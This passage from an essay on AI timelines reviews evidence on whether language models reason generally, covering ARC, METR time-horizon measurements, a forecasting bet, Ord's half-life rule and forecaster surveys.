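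He had reservations about this evidence. In one disguised version, an object could "feast" another object, which isn't ordinary English, and a version with random strings would have baffled most people too. A commenter had found errors in the scheduling paper. Unreliability was another possible explanation. The AI researchers Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken had pointed out that a model with a 5% failure rate per step will usually fail a 15-step task. If that was the cause, further scaling should help.

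His probabilities at the time were:

| Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|
| Models keep improving on blocks and ARC as they grow | 75% |
| Models alone reach 85% on ARC before systems that combine them with other software | 10% |
| The next generation reaches 85% with Python and a simple loop | 60% |
| The generation after that does so | 75% |
| The current architecture, with tools, comes to do original AI research | 65% |

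He wasn't confident in the last figure and wouldn't have bet on either side of it. Still, he thought language models would probably end up doing AI research, even though he was unsure whether they could reason generally. He gave a probability of about one third to everything else, including the need for a breakthrough.

Researchers then tested OpenAI's o1-preview on the block problems. It did much better than earlier models on both the ordinary and the disguised versions, which he took as significant evidence that language models can reason generally. In a review 18 months after publishing his post, he wrote that essentially all the evidence he had found most compelling no longer held for leading models within four months. Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had also passed 85% on the original ARC puzzles, to little notice. He still thought that generality matters greatly for timelines, but he now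 considered his claim that we should be unsure about generality only "somewhat true".

He is more confident in *General Reasoning in LLMs*, his introduction to the series of posts that followed. If nothing unexpected interrupts progress, he gives an 85% chance that language models will contribute meaningfully to AI research. He gives an 80% chance that they will reach AGI, meaning that they can do the large majority of cognitive tasks as well as a large majority of people. He gives no date for either outcome, so the figures concern whether current methods will achieve them, not when.

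His experience is a good reason to distrust forecasts that rest on what current models can't do. It is weaker evidence that the models acquired general reasoning, because developers can train them for famous tests. The improvement on disguised problems is better evidence, since having seen the ordinary version helps a model less there.

### A network that can't divide long numbers

One argument for short timelines, made in 2022, starts from language models' failure to execute algorithms. GPT-3 was still the usual example of a large language model at the time. The argument's author put the median date for AGI at about 2030.

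GPT-3 does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so some numbers will always be too long for it to divide in a single step. Yet the same network could write working code and, with a little help, fairly consistent stories. Much of what people call intelligence evidently fits into a fixed amount of computation, which raises the question of whether the kind of intelligence we care about might be simpler than integer division. It can't literally be simpler if a generally intelligent system has to be able to divide.

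If such a limited network can do so much, it should be able to do much more without the limit. Researchers already knew that a written chain of thought removes that limit. On this view, AGI might not need any other breakthrough.

The prediction about written reasoning has held up well, as GPT-5's multiplication results show. The argument also makes algorithm tests weaker evidence for both sides. If GPT-3 could write code but not divide, broad ability doesn't depend on exact execution, and a network may learn to divide without gaining any broad ability.

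The argument is weakest where it moves from "more capable than anyone expected" to "close to general". GPT-3's successes showed that people had underestimated fixed-computation networks, but they didn't show how far away AGI still was. The author also had reasons unrelated to algorithms, including growing investment. For example, Nvidia's quarterly data-centre revenue had risen about 25-fold in six years.

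### Doubts about the route

In *My model of what is going on with LLMs*, Wyeth (2025) drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the same limit. Wyeth, who works on mathematical theories of intelligence, argued that training a network to predict the next token makes deliberation across many tokens essentially impossible.

One reader pointed out to Wyeth that each position in a transformer can use the internal results from earlier positions, so training rewards a network for early work that will be useful hundreds of tokens later. Wyeth agreed that this removed an important part of his case. Another reader replied that the number of layers still limits how many successive steps the network can take without outputting intermediate results. Wyeth accepted this too and said he had conceded too much to the first reader.

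His remaining doubt was about written reasoning. To reason well in writing, a model has to choose words that will help it later, and he suspected that nobody knew how to train this effectively. He also thought it telling that language models, which know far more than any person, had made no new scientific connections. A reader replied with a second-hand story about a chemist who was stuck on one step of a synthesis. A language model suggested a fix that worked, and the chemist couldn't find the idea anywhere online.

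Thane Ruthenis argued more broadly in *A Bear Case* (2025) that models would keep improving but that no known way of improving them would be enough for AGI, though he was not fully committed to this view. The view is difficult to test with benchmarks because he also expected scores to rise.

Another 2025 argument against AGI in the near future does rely on an algorithm experiment, in which Apple gave language models the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. The result isn't enough to support the argument's claim that language models mostly memorise. The argument's other main claim, that gains from scaling are slowing, matters more for timelines and doesn't depend on puzzles.

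### A bet on eight-hour tasks

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with a METR researcher, gives the example of picking, from a few file names, the file most likely to contain a password. This takes people a few seconds, and GPT-2 could do it. A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, mentions a much longer task, speeding up a Python program with a graphics processor, which takes a specialist about eight hours. METR's paper found that horizons were doubling every seven months, perhaps faster recently.

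In 2025, Wyeth and the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo looked for a prediction they disagreed on. Kokotajlo expected AI systems to be able to program autonomously better than people by 2030, with even odds by mid-2028, and Wyeth did not. They agreed that the growth of horizons was a good test. If it faltered, Kokotajlo would considerably lengthen his timelines, and if it continued, Wyeth would become very worried that AGI was near.

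Wyeth bet Kokotajlo that horizons would level off before they reached eight hours. He thought tasks of roughly that length would require a model to build up a detailed understanding of the problem as it worked, and he doubted that language models could do this.

METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, so Wyeth conceded. Kokotajlo asked him to send the money to the charity GiveDirectly. Wyeth said he now considered very short timelines more likely than not, though METR's measurements were not his main reason.

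The evidence behind the concession is noisy. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, written by a METR employee in 2026, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so it included values below eight hours. *How to game the METR plot* notes that only 14 of METR's tasks take between one and four hours, the range in which the best models progressed during 2025.

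Individual results further support Wyeth's concession. METR's collection had 19 software tasks with estimated lengths above eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. The METR employee made forecasts for 2026 in mid-January, and the ones about software already looked much too conservative a month later.

The result doesn't refute every sceptic. Another participant in these discussions would also have bet on horizons above eight hours, but expected models to fall increasingly short of those figures in real work, where tasks are messier. There is some evidence of such a gap. METR found that maintainers would reject about half of the recent AI agents' solutions that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* also distinguishes software that a model can build through small improvements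 from software that needs clever ideas, where making small improvements helps less.

By late 2026, METR's time-horizon estimates had reached the limit of what its tasks could measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR treats estimates above 16 hours as unreliable, and its estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was "at least" 16 hours. We therefore can't use these estimates to determine whether the trend has continued, slowed or accelerated since then.

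### From 50% to 56%

The bet was informative because the two sides had predicted different outcomes. The rival views rarely make such different predictions about experiments on algorithms, and a hypothetical example with numbers shows how much this matters.

Suppose we think it equally likely that current methods will lead to general reasoning and that they won't. A small transformer then passes a test of length extrapolation. We would have given it a 90% chance of passing if current methods lead to general reasoning and 70% if they don't, because a good positional encoding or a helpful format can produce the same result either way. By Bayes' rule, the new probability that current methods lead to general reasoning is

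(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.45 / 0.80 ≈ 0.56.

The result changes the estimated chance of AGI by a given date even less. Suppose, again for illustration, that the chance of AGI by 2030 is 40% if current methods lead to general reasoning and 5% if they don't. The passed test then raises the overall chance from 22.5% to 24.7%.

On the same assumptions, a failure would lower the 50% to 25%, because failure is three times as likely if current methods are inadequate. This may explain why failures attract so much attention. But networks often fail for mundane reasons, such as an awkward format or an unlucky random seed. If the chance of passing were 60% with adequate methods and 50% with inadequate ones, a failure would lower our estimate only from 50% to about 44%.

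Many successes together can be stronger evidence than one. Ten independent successes, each with the original likelihood ratio of 0.9 to 0.7, would raise a probability of 50% to about 93%. But real experiments are far from independent, because they often use the same type of network and the same few tasks. Researchers are also more likely to publish an extrapolation method that works. Ten papers on addition are therefore much weaker evidence than ten independent results.

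A better test would be one that a network with only a narrow skill should fail. Suppose a network would have a 60% chance of passing if current methods lead to general reasoning, and a 10% chance if they don't. Someone who thought it 50% likely that current methods lead to general reasoning should then raise that to about 86% after one pass. Tests of transfer to unrelated reasoning come closest to this, but so far training on execution alone has produced little clear transfer outside code.

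### The half-life of an AI agent

A time horizon at 50% is of limited use to an employer who needs work done correctly nearly every time. In 2025, the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple way to convert between success rates. He suggested that an AI agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, as measured in human working time. Its success rate then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

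S(t) = 2^(−t/h).

This is the calculation for long executions with minutes in place of steps. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have these horizons at higher success rates:

| Success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes |

The 99% horizon is always about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, so it reaches any given length about six doublings later. *When AI builds itself* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the doubling time at roughly four months. At that rate, six doublings take about two years, so a forecast based on 50% horizons would be about two years too early for work that needs 99% reliability.

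Ord's rule did not fit Claude Opus 4.5 well. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gives the model's 50% horizon as about five hours. Ord's rule then implies an 80% horizon of 97 minutes, but METR's estimate was only about half an hour. This is probably because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. If some contain a step the model can't do and others are easy throughout, the model will fail some short tasks and still complete many long ones. The Checker Jumping results had a similar pattern, with a few moves causing most of the failures. Ord's rule is a reasonable first approximation, but the delay before models become highly reliable could be quite different from two years.

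Some forecasters expect the trend to speed up. A commenter on *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* argued that an AI that could do ten-year tasks with almost perfect reliability would hardly need another four doublings to do 160-year ones. The commenter suggested that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before, and made a rough calculation with the forecaster Eli Lifland that gave AGI in 2028.

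On that assumption, infinitely many doublings take only ten times as long as the first. The horizon becomes infinite after 70 months if the first doubling takes seven months, and after 40 months if it takes four. A three-month difference in one uncertain measurement therefore moves the predicted date by two and a half years.

### One model, two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Chollet's newest benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, tests the part of general reasoning that long addition does not test, by putting a system in unfamiliar interactive environments, all of which people can solve. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, no leading model scored above 0.5%. By July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%.

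*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports two scores for the same model. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The Foundation uses the lower score to compare Astra with other models, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

The 37-point gap is evidence against the premise that scaffolding can't make up for what a model lacks, since on this benchmark it evidently made up for almost everything. The lower figure is the better measure of what the network can do by itself, but the higher one is useful for forecasting the effects of AI because companies will use their models with whatever software works best. Even the lower figure reflects a much larger change in six months than we would expect from most arguments about fundamental limits.

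A high score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that a system can carry a research project through several months, because people can master each of its environments in one sitting.

### What forecasters base their dates on

Current forecasts differ widely, partly because they define AGI differently. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, who have a strong record of general forecasting.

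In July 2026, the community on the forecasting site Metaculus predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032 and a weaker version in August 2028. The expert survey ran in April and May, before the large gains on ARC-AGI-3, and the Institute itself has suggested that the median expert substantially underestimates progress.

*Reactions to METR task length paper are insane* also arrives at around 2050 from an outside view, which relies on broad historical patterns rather than the details of the technology. Its author welcomed METR's measurements as one of the few recent reasons to shorten his timelines, but thought people were reading far too much into them.

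Few of these forecasters use experiments on algorithms. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* lists Dziri et al. and Zhou et al. as further reading, but its main evidence comes from planning, scheduling and ARC. The 2022 argument for short timelines uses a theoretical limit on division, and Wyeth's original case uses a similar limit on computation. Kokotajlo and the METR employee reason largely from time horizons on software tasks, where a model can run a program instead of doing the arithmetic itself. The 2025 argument that cites the Tower of Hanoi does use an experiment on algorithms, but one that tested commercial models rather than small networks trained from scratch.

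None of them bases a date on whether a network trained on short sums can solve long ones. That seems right, because such a result should change a 50% credence only slightly.
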